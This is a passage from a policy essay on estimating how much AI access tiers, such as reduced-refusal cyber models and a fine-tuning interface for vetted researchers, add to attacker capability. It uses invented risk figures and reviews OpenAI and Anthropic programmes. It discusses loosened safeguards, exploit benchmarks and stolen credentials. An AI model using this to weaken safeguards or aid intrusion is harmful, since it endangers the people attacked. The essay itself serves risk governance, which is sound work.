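That is one extra event in about eight years, or $240,000 of expected harm a year, 200 times as much as with the 50 groups. The affordance and the uplift per attempt are the same in both cases. The difference comes from the number of hostile people with access, which is 20 here and averages 0.1 with the 50 groups.

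This comparison is more reliable than either estimate alone because an error in the 1% changes both estimates by the same factor. If the true figure is 0.1% or 10%, the ratio is still 200. The ratio would change if the two sets of attackers differed. If the 20 public users were all apprentices on the earlier skill ladder, with an uplift of 4 points, they would cause 0.04 extra events, about 67 times as many as the vetted groups. The ratio would fall to 20 if there were only two hostile public users, or if each group's chance of compromise were 2%.

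### Which inputs matter most

The table divides and multiplies each input by ten while keeping the others fixed.

| Input | Ten times lower | Central | Ten times higher | Extra events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 5 | 50 | 500 | 0.00006 to 0.006 |
| Chance of compromise | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.00006 to 0.006 |
| Attempts per compromise | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 0.00006 to 0.006 |
| Uplift | 1.2 points | 12 points | 70 points (maximum) | 0.00006 to 0.0035 |
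| Share that becomes real harm | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0.00006 to 0.006 |

Because the inputs multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold. Uplift cannot be ten times higher, however, because the open model already succeeds 30% of the time. The inputs that matter most are therefore those most likely to be wrong by a large factor.

The number of groups is known because the developer chooses it. Across the 95% interval for uplift, 5.7 to 18.3 points, the result ranges only from about 0.0003 to 0.0009. Using default access as the baseline, with an uplift of 32 points, would raise it only to 0.0016. The other three inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For example, if whoever got the interface made 200 attacks a year, like the ransomware gang Murray and colleagues describe, the estimate would be 40 times higher, at 0.024.

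The share of successes that become real harm is probably the least certain input, because nobody can run the experiment that would measure it. The chance of compromise matters more for the choice between vetted and public access because, unlike that share, it changes the ratio of their expected harms. Developers could also estimate the chance of compromise better by recording how often outside users lose credentials or misuse their accounts.

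Measuring uplift is still worthwhile, since an uplift of zero makes the product zero and the developer can stop there. But once a test has shown an uplift of roughly 12 points, doubling the number of test tasks would do little to narrow the final range, and the effort would be better spent on the other inputs.

If the three uncertain inputs were all ten times too low, the true figure would be 0.6 events a year. If they were all ten times too high, it would be 0.0000006. Both extremes are unlikely if the inputs are independent. Suppose each input has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of ten of its central value, with errors equally likely in either direction on a logarithmic scale. Then the result has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of about 54 of the central estimate, or between 0.00001 and 0.03 events a year.

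This kind of uncertainty also raises the expected number of extra events, because a tenfold underestimate adds far more events than a tenfold overestimate removes. Under the same assumptions, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected number is about 0.011 a year, nearly 20 times the 0.0006 obtained by multiplying the best guesses. A developer that publishes only the product of its best guesses would therefore understate the expected harm, even if each guess were as likely to be too high as too low.

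Some precautions reduce the risk by a predictable factor despite this uncertainty. If the developer could detect each compromise and close the account after the first attempt instead of the fifth, expected harm would fall by 80%, regardless of how likely a compromise is or how often a successful attempt leads to real harm.

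## What published access policies say about added risk, and what they leave out

A developer that had estimated the added risk at, say, 0.0006 extra events a year could publish that figure with its access rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their safeguards for approved security professionals. Their programme pages cover who can apply, what approved users may do and how they must protect their accounts, but include no estimate of how much the extra access helps an attacker. Two companies are too few to show how rare such estimates are across the industry, though these programmes are a natural place to look for one because each offers a defined set of affordances to people the company has vetted.

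### Access for security professionals

Much defensive security work looks like an attack. A team that wants to know whether a flaw is serious may have to write code that exploits it, and a model's safeguards often block requests for such code.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). By late November, the programme covered a dozen models in two tiers, according to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, its cybersecurity product. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red extends this to newer general models and adds specialised cyber models. The most capable of these, GPT-6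 Cyber, needs separate approval. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity and released it first to selected Red customers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

Anthropic's equivalent programme had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Defense Access covers work such as incident response, and Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attacks. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application for it with the US government. According to an October version of Anthropic's page, members of Project Glasswing, an earlier access programme, will move to Specialized Access.

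In the table, "baseline" means any statement of what users or attackers could do without the access.

| Programme | What it adds | Who qualifies | Reason for limits | Baseline | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models | Approved individuals and organisations | Misuse, or misaligned models | OpenAI's own models | Request completion rate only |
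| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on more models; specialised cyber models | Approved organisations | The same | OpenAI's own models | Request completion rate only |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Fewer blocks on defensive work | Verified individuals and organisations | Misuse, diversion or compelled access | None | None |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Exploit development and authorised attacks | Organisations with offensive teams, up to 75 users | The same, with stricter requirements | None | None |
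| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same, with the strictest requirements | None | None |
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 of API credits | Researchers whose proposals OpenAI accepts | Limited subsidy | None | None |

Both companies discuss risk in words. In its application form for Trusted Access, OpenAI says that vetting won't prevent all misuse but, together with its other safeguards, will significantly reduce the risk of harm. That could mean a reduction of a third or of 99%. On its October page, Anthropic listed reasons for turning an organisation down, such as the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or forces the organisation to give them access. It also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The December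 version no longer has this list.

Anthropic requires organisations applying for Specialized Access to describe the work they can't do with Red Team Access, the tier below. This covers what the extra access would add to the applicant's own work, but Anthropic publishes no matching comparison of what it would add for an attacker.

### Programmes for researchers

The companies' general research programmes offer free credits rather than deeper access. According to OpenAI (2025), its Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 of credits, valid for a year, for models that are already public. The credits pay for ordinary use, so they hardly change what a grantee can do. Researchers have to request higher rate limits from OpenAI separately. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a similar offer for research on AI safety and alignment.

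OpenAI lists misuse and robustness among the topics it wants to support, but grantees must follow its normal usage policies. A researcher studying how fine-tuning weakens refusals would get help with costs but no permission to fine-tune. The hypothetical interface for 50 research groups therefore has no close equivalent in either programme. The security tiers are a better comparison, although they are for people who defend computer systems rather than study models.

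### A measure of refusals

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) comes closest to a published estimate of added risk. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
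| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised the share of these requests answered by only half a percentage point, because the model still refused nearly all of them. Moving to Red added 93 points, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. The training had a more mixed effect on skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on a benchmark called ExploitGym, but worse at finding and reporting vulnerabilities. It also did worse on a harder exploitation test with the standard limit on steps.

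OpenAI measured completed requests rather than successful attacks, and compared its models only with one another. Suppose the closed model in the running example attempts 15% of requests for help with an intrusion by default and 95% after fine-tuning, a gap of 80 points (both percentages are invented). An open-weight model without refusals might also attempt 95%, so an attacker who switched from it to the fine-tuned closed model would gain nothing on this measure. The uplift would still be 12 points, because uplift depends on how often the attempts succeed.

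A test of skill comes closer to measuring marginal uplift. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report, gives ExploitGym scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, 42.4% for the general model GPT-6 Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If Astra rarely refused during the test, the 6.1-point gap between it and GPT-6 Cyber is mostly a difference in skill. To estimate marginal uplift, OpenAI would also have to test the best open alternative. It compared its own model with rival open models in the gpt-oss study, but that study assessed a release of weights.

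### Possible reasons for the omission

Neither company explains on its programme pages why it leaves out an estimate, so every explanation involves some inference, though some have more evidence than others.

No rule requires a numerical estimate of the risk that access adds. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cybersecurity, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that rating would not change with the number of customers. The marginal-risk clauses in companies' frameworks also concern whole models. The EU's Code of Practice refers to "appropriate" access, which doesn't in itself call for a number. There is good evidence that OpenAI's framework works this way, but the claim that this explains the missing estimate is an inference.

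**The products change too fast for an estimate of added risk to stay current.** GPT-5.5-Cyber was OpenAI's specialised model in June. By late November only existing customers could use it, and OpenAI plans to remove it from the API in February 2027. An estimate made in June would have needed replacing before the end of the year, even if no better open model had appeared. But OpenAI publishes benchmark scores for each new model even though they go out of date just as quickly.

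**The cost of testing is a weak explanation for having no comparison at all.** Daybreak now has at least 16 combinations of tier and model with reduced refusals, and a large trial with human participants for each would be too expensive, since one such trial cost $1.9 million. Automated tests cost less. OpenAI had already run GPT-5.6-Cyber through several of them, so a comparison would mainly have required preparing and testing an open-weight model as well, which takes skilled work.

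**A published figure could help attackers.** This concern is reasonable, though I found no direct evidence that it influenced either company. In the running example, the interface saves an attacker $1,905 per success, and anyone selling stolen logins could use that number to set a price. A list of tasks on which the closed model beats every open one would be even more useful to them. However, OpenAI has already published that Red completes 95% of advanced requests and Blue 2%, so an attacker knows which account to steal.

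**Lawyers may advise against publishing an estimate.** A company that predicted 0.12 harmful events a year and went ahead would have given the first victim evidence that it foresaw the harm. OpenAI does try to limit its liability. The terms in its application form require a customer to cover third-party claims against OpenAI if someone uses the customer's approved accounts in breach of the rules, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. But most technology companies try to limit their liability, so these terms are weak evidence of why OpenAI publishes no estimate.

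**Commercial secrecy** would explain the missing estimate with fewer assumptions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue and declined to name the organisations with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. Either result of an uplift test could hurt sales. A low figure would suggest that customers could get much the same from a free model, and a high one might lead regulators to ask why the product is on sale. The link between these facts and the missing estimate is again an inference.

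Eligibility rules are easier to defend than risk estimates because a reviewer can check whether a testing firm has a recognised accreditation, but nobody can easily check a claim that the firm has a 0.2% chance of being compromised. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with banks' customer checks. Banks verify each customer's identity, establish what their normal activity looks like and examine high-risk customers more closely. The programme pages show that both companies rely on eligibility rules, but not that they chose them as a substitute for estimates.

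Governments also influence some access limits. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that it began with a small preview at the US government's request. When a government asks for a restriction, the developer may not have its own estimate of the added risk to explain it.

OpenAI published the gpt-oss study even though the work was expensive, gave attackers some information about the model and exposed the company to blame if the conclusion proved wrong. Cost, help to attackers and legal exposure therefore can't fully explain why OpenAI has not published such an estimate for its access tiers. One difference is that OpenAI can close a Daybreak account but could not take back the gpt-oss weights after release. A company has little reason to estimate added risk when less is at stake in each decision and no rule requires an estimate. This is probably the main reason, but the public record would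 look much the same if OpenAI were keeping its estimates secret for commercial reasons.

### The case for saying nothing

Developers have a strong argument that an uplift figure is the wrong tool for deciding who gets access. An access tier gives about the same uplift to any two attackers of equal skill, so the figure can't help a reviewer tell an honest testing firm from a front for criminals. The reviewer can use evidence about the firm's identity, staff and security instead.

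The rules also affect the inputs that matter most, such as the number of hostile people with access, which accounted for the 200-fold difference between public and vetted access in the running example. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks, which should make dishonest users less likely, and phishing-resistant login methods, which make credentials harder to steal. It also limits the number of users. By default, it keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse, which could cut the number of attempts an attacker gets. These measures are worth having whether the uplift is 5 points or 20.

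A published figure might also seem more precise than it is. Most people would remember the example's 0.0006 events a year and forget the wide range around it. OpenAI's acknowledgment that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk is vague, but it doesn't create this false impression.

Delaying access also hurts defenders, who, OpenAI argues, have only a limited time to prepare before attackers use AI at scale. It reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have chained together. Google issued a fix after OpenAI reported them. If every new tier had to wait for months of uplift tests, defenders would find such flaws later. A measure of marginal uplift would leave out this benefit because it covers only the harm from access.

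These are good reasons to decide individual applications by eligibility, but weaker reasons for never estimating the uplift of a whole tier, because that estimate helps determine how strict the eligibility rules should be. If attackers could do as much with a free model as with Daybreak Blue, vetting applicants for Blue would slow defenders down without protecting anyone.

Some security researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI's own figures give this some support, since Blue completed only 2% of advanced requests in August. But the open-weight models might handle those requests badly. Settling the question would require testing Blue and those models on the same tasks.

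### Contesting a refusal

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a security researcher described applying to the programme as an individual. The identity check succeeded, but OpenAI then told the applicant that it either could not verify their identity or considered the account ineligible. Support staff reportedly said they could not escalate the case. Anthropic had accepted the same person immediately. The researcher suspected a bug and may have been right, and one complaint can't show how often this happens. But because the message gave both explanations, the applicant could not tell what to correct.

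Both companies offer ways to challenge some decisions. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence. Approved users can also use a form to report requests that the safeguards blocked by mistake, according to a copy of an email from Anthropic (2026) that a third party posted online. OpenAI directs approved users with the same problem to its support staff. Safety researchers who think OpenAI has wrongly suspended them can appeal through its help centre.

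These routes suit mistakes of fact, such as an application from the wrong account or a harmless request that a filter misread. They are much less useful to a researcher who accepts the facts but thinks the company has overestimated the danger. The researcher might show that an open-weight model already does everything the requested tier would allow. But without a stated baseline, it is unclear whether that would answer the company's concern. Both companies also keep wide discretion. OpenAI's terms let it suspend access for any reason it considers necessary to protect its services or business.

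Suppose the developer in the running example turns down a 51st research group. By its best guesses, the 50 accepted groups together add $1,200 of expected harm a year, or $24 each. The developer thinks the new group has a 10% chance of being compromised, compared with 0.2% for each accepted group, so this group alone would add another $1,200. If the group knew that, it could respond with evidence about its staff and security. If the developer had instead refused because it thought the interface gave attackers too much uplift, the group could test a newer open model and argue that the 12-point gap had closed. A group that is told only that it is "not eligible" doesn't know which evidence to collect.

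Developers can reply that detailed reasons for a rejection also help dishonest applicants. A front company that learns its business registration looked too recent will wait and try again. Anthropic already accepts some of this risk by publishing the evidence it wants from applicants. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access with a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or similar proof of recent work.

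The risk is a good reason to keep suspicions about a particular applicant private, but it doesn't apply to the tier's uplift, which is the same for every applicant and doesn't show how the developer checks them.

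## How an access policy could publish an estimate

A developer could publish one page on each affordance without revealing how it judges individual applicants. The entry below covers the fine-tuning interface. Most of its invented figures come from earlier sections, but the dates, six open models, computing budget and risk bands are new. An independent evaluator or regulator would get the full entry, and everyone else would get the public version.

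| Field | Full entry | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance and existing access | Fine-tuning of one version of the closed model through a hosted interface; grantees already have ordinary API access, with filters on | Same |
| Threat scenario | A practitioner with one group's login breaks into a company's network; the attack steps that the tasks cover | Network intrusion by an attacker with a few years' experience |
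| Baseline and date | The best of six open-weight models on March 1, with its name and the testers' modifications | The names of all six models and the date |
| Test design and budget | 200 tasks, three arms, one attempt per task, $50 of computing per attempt; task list and training data | Same, without the task list and training data |
| Change in success | 30% to 42%, or 12 points (95% interval 5.7 to 18.3); 32 points over default access; the result for each task | Same, without the result for each task |
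| Change in cost and skill | $6,667 to $4,762 per success; 0, 4, 12, 8 and 2 points at the five skill levels | About 29% cheaper; most useful at intermediate skill |
| Who could obtain access | 50 vetted groups, about 200 people; a 0.2% chance of compromise per group per year, divided by route | 50 vetted groups, about 200 people |
| Resulting risk | Best guess 0.0006 extra harmful events a year; expected number 0.011; 90% range 0.00001 to 0.03 | Medium band |
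| Main uncertainty | The share of test successes that would become real harm | Same |
| Expiry | September 1, or earlier after any of the listed events | Same |

The low band covers fewer than 0.001 extra harmful events a year, the medium band 0.001 to 0.1, and the high band anything above that. The developer puts the interface in the medium band based on the expected number, 0.011, which allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The best guess of 0.0006 would have put it in the low band. A band that spans a factor of 100 is crude, but the estimate's 90% range is even wider, spanning a factor of about 3,000.

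Bands are more useful if each has a consequence. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts releases into three zones. Green allows full release, yellow allows restricted or staged release (for instance to vetted researchers), and red suspends release. An affordance's band could determine who has to approve granting it. Anthropic already has a similar rule for whole models. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision in addition to its executives.

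The entry gives both success rates because a 12-point gap alone doesn't show whether attackers started from 3% or 30%. Anthropic's policy includes a similar, qualitative commitment to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to what other developers' models already make possible.

### Public and restricted fields

Outside readers need enough detail to judge whether the comparison was fair. Attackers would gain most from learning which tasks the interface does best, which open model is the strongest alternative, how to modify that model, and which route into the research groups is easiest. The policy can name all six open models without saying which is strongest. Readers can then object if an obvious candidate is missing, but an attacker still has to find the best one. The policy can also publish the four counts behind the confidence interval (50, 34,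 10 and 106 tasks), since they don't identify any task.

Totals can still leak information if the groups of tasks are small. An attacker learns nearly as much from a score of five out of five on "stealing passwords" as from the individual results. Successive entries can also leak information. If the interface solves 84 of 200 tasks in March and 94 of 210 in September, and the only change is ten new tasks on one technique, readers can work out that it solved all ten. The developer should set a minimum group size, such as 30 tasks, and apply it to the differences between entries as well.

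Ranges and percentages hide figures that have a direct commercial use. A seller of stolen logins would learn less from "about 29% cheaper" than from the saving in dollars.

The developer can publish some restricted details later. Once a downloadable model also solves 42% of the tasks, the list of tasks that only the interface could solve is much less useful to attackers. It may still show them where AI-assisted attacks work well, so the developer should also wait until defenders have fixed any real flaws in the tasks. Until then, the public can't fully check the estimate the developer is relying on, so someone independent needs the full version from the start.

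### Precedents for partial disclosure

Besides its system cards, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under the policy it adopted in 2026. The report adds an assessment of overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company may redact a report for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It promises to say when it has redacted something and tries to give a brief reason. In the contents list of the February 2026 report, for example, Anthropic replaced one appendix's title with "[Appendix redacted]".

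Outside reviewers can see material that the public version of a report leaves out. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review itself. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

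This is a good model for the restricted version of an entry, because the reviewer disagreed with the developer in public without releasing the confidential evidence. But Anthropic commits to a full outside review only when the report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that outsiders can't properly assess the conclusions. The trust can also request a review.

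The closest official precedent is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), from NIST, the US standards agency. It explicitly addresses marginal risk and tells developers to account for tools that attackers already have. For each deployment, NIST recommends recording the level of access and the assessed misuse risk, two of the main fields in the entry. It suggests publishing as much about the evaluations as public safety allows, and says developers may need to share sensitive documentation only with national security authorities. NIST also recommends comparing past risk assessments with what happened, which the developer could do each time it renews the entry.

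The guidance is voluntary and currently has little force. The January 2025 text was a second draft, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives March 15 of that year as the comment deadline. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the consultation as closed, but NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The misuse safety case discussed earlier is built around a hypothetical developer, so it only shows what a developer could disclose. AISI argues that thresholds tied to safeguard tests would make decisions about deployment and access more transparent, and it links to an interactive version of the model behind the case. A developer could publish the formula for its access estimate in the same way, with ranges in place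 of the confidential inputs, so readers could see which assumptions would change the band.

None of these precedents provides a standard recipient for the restricted fields. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. Any of these agencies, third parties or evaluators could hold the full entry. Until a law requires one of them to hold it, the developer decides who sees it.

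### When an estimate expires

The entry expires six months after the test. The period should start on the day of the test because publication and review can take up much of it. METR's November review appeared nearly four months after July 15, the date to which the August risk report applied. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called even the shorter delay before the report came out "quite a while".

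If the closed model stays the same, an old estimate is more likely to overstate uplift than to understate it, because open alternatives keep improving. The more dangerous changes are on the developer's side, and these should end the estimate immediately. For the fine-tuning interface, the list of events could be:

- the developer puts a new model behind the interface;
- it gives the same groups another affordance, such as disabled filters;
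- the number of groups passes 100;
- someone finds that a safeguard the estimate relied on was off;
- attackers compromise two groups within a year, or use the interface in a real attack;
- a new open-weight model beats the baseline by at least 5 points on a sample of the tasks.

The fourth event is realistic, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows. The limit of two compromised groups comes from the estimate. If each group has a 0.2% chance of compromise per year, the chance of two or more compromises in a year is about 0.5%, so if that happens, the 0.2% figure is probably too low. A single compromise has a 9.5% chance, so it is weaker evidence.

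The last event would usually lower the estimate, so the developer can keep the interface open while it runs a new test. After any of the others, the developer should at least stop admitting new groups. The policy also needs a rule for an entry that expires without a replacement, or the expiry date will have no effect. One option is to end all access 30 days later, which gives the groups time to finish their experiments and the developer a reason to run a new test.

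### From the entry to a decision

The entry covers only harm. The developer also has to estimate the research it would lose by refusing access. Suppose it values the 50 groups' findings at $2 million a year, the amount it would have to pay its own staff for the same work. (This and the other figures below are invented.)

The expected number of extra events is 0.011 a year, which at $2 million each comes to $22,000 of harm a year. Across the 90% range, harm runs from about $20 to $65,000 a year. Granting access is better than refusing it throughout that range, and still better if all three uncertain inputs are ten times too low, which would raise the harm to $1.2 million. The developer doesn't need an exact value for the research, since any value above $65,000 a year gives the same decision across the 90% range.

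Suppose the developer considers opening the interface to the public, which would add another $1 million of research a year. Its best guess is that 20 hostile users would cause $240,000 of harm, which is less than the benefit. But if the number of hostile users, their attempts and the share that becomes real harm are each as uncertain as the inputs for the vetted groups, the 90% range is about $4,400 to $13 million. The decision changes at 0.5 extra events a year, about four times the best guess. Expected harm, which counts the worst outcomes in proportion to their probability, is about $4.5 million, so on these figures the developer should keep the interface closed to the public.

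More information could reverse that decision. The developer might admit a small random sample of applicants for three months and count how many try to misuse the interface. If the results suggested two hostile users in the general public, expected harm would fall to about $170,000 and opening access would be worthwhile. If the results confirmed 20, expected harm would be about $1.7 million and the developer would still refuse.

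The developer can also offer less than full access. In supervised sessions, an employee checks each training set and watches how the group uses the fine-tuned copy. This stops an attacker after one attempt instead of five, but it slows the research and takes staff time. The developer could also admit only the ten most productive groups, or offer a smaller model. The smaller model solves 28% of the tasks after fine-tuning, slightly fewer than the best open alternative, but findings about it might not apply to the main model. The last three columns show the value of the research minus expected harm, in millions of dollars a year, for three levels of damage per event.

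| Option | Research value | Extra events a year | $2 million | $100 million | $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, 50 groups | $2.0 million | 0.011 | 2.0 | 0.9 | −20.0 |
| Supervised sessions, 50 groups | $1.2 million | 0.0022 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −3.2 |
| Full access, 10 groups | $0.8 million | 0.0022 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.6 |
| Smaller model, 50 groups | $0.6 million | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
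| Refusal | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full access is best if an event costs $2 million, supervised sessions if it costs $100 million, and the smaller model if it costs $2 billion. The smaller model's estimated uplift is zero, but with a margin of error like that of the earlier test, its true uplift could be as high as 4 points. At $2 billion per event, an uplift of a third of a point would cancel the $600,000 benefit from research. A developer facing damage on that scale would need much stronger evidence to prefer the smaller model to refusal.

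People outside the company would suffer most of the harm, while the developer would get much of the benefit and may overvalue the research. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between estimated and actual risk, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. A simple margin could be to require that the research be worth at least ten times the harm at the top of the 90% range. The 50 groups pass this test because their research is worth $2 million, compared with $65,000 of harm.

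### Objections to publishing

Critics may call an estimate like this falsely precise, since risk figures for frontier AI often rest on expert consultation, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Publishing a band and naming the main uncertainty solves the presentation problem, because the public version then contains no figure like "0.0006 events a year" to quote out of context. But the calculation still depends on judgment, including about how large the errors could be. If each uncertain input could be wrong by a factor of 30 instead of ten, the expected number of events would exceed 0.1 and the interface would move to the high band. The decision to admit the 50 groups would stay the same, and that stability is a better reason to trust the decision than the band is.

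Another objection is that the entries would show attackers which affordances are most worth stealing. Withholding task results and dollar figures reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a gap of 12 points still shows that the interface is useful. Publishing an uplift close to zero does little harm and may deter attackers. But if a developer published small gaps and withheld large ones, attackers would soon learn what a missing figure meant. The developer should therefore decide in advance which fields to withhold and follow the same rule for every affordance. If even a band would reveal too much, the developer should send the whole entry only to the regulator or evaluator.

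Developers could also choose baselines that make the uplift look small. If they list the open models, the date and the uplift over default access, readers can easily spot the crudest cases. But outsiders can't tell whether the testers prepared the open model far more thoroughly than an attacker would, so an evaluator needs to see the restricted fields and repeat part of the test. That check would largely answer this concern, but without it readers of the public version must still mostly trust the developer.

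The same problem applies to the bands. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the change in its introduction. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's account, its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. But a reader who saw only the verdict could mistake a new definition for a safer model. A developer that changes its bands should publish the next few results under both the old and new bands.

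Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Testing the interface takes 600 attempts at $50 each, or $30,000 of computing, plus several weeks of engineers' time. Developers all need much the same baseline, so they could share the cost of testing the open models.

Some decisions don't require a test. If the developer assumed the maximum possible uplift of 70 points instead of the measured 12, the expected number of events for the 50 groups would be about 0.07 a year. That is still in the medium band, and the expected harm of about $130,000 is still far below the value of the research. The developer could write "not tested, maximum assumed" in the entry, make the same decision, and save the money for cases where the decision does depend on uplift, such as opening the interface to the public. A large human trial would make sense only when much more is at stake.
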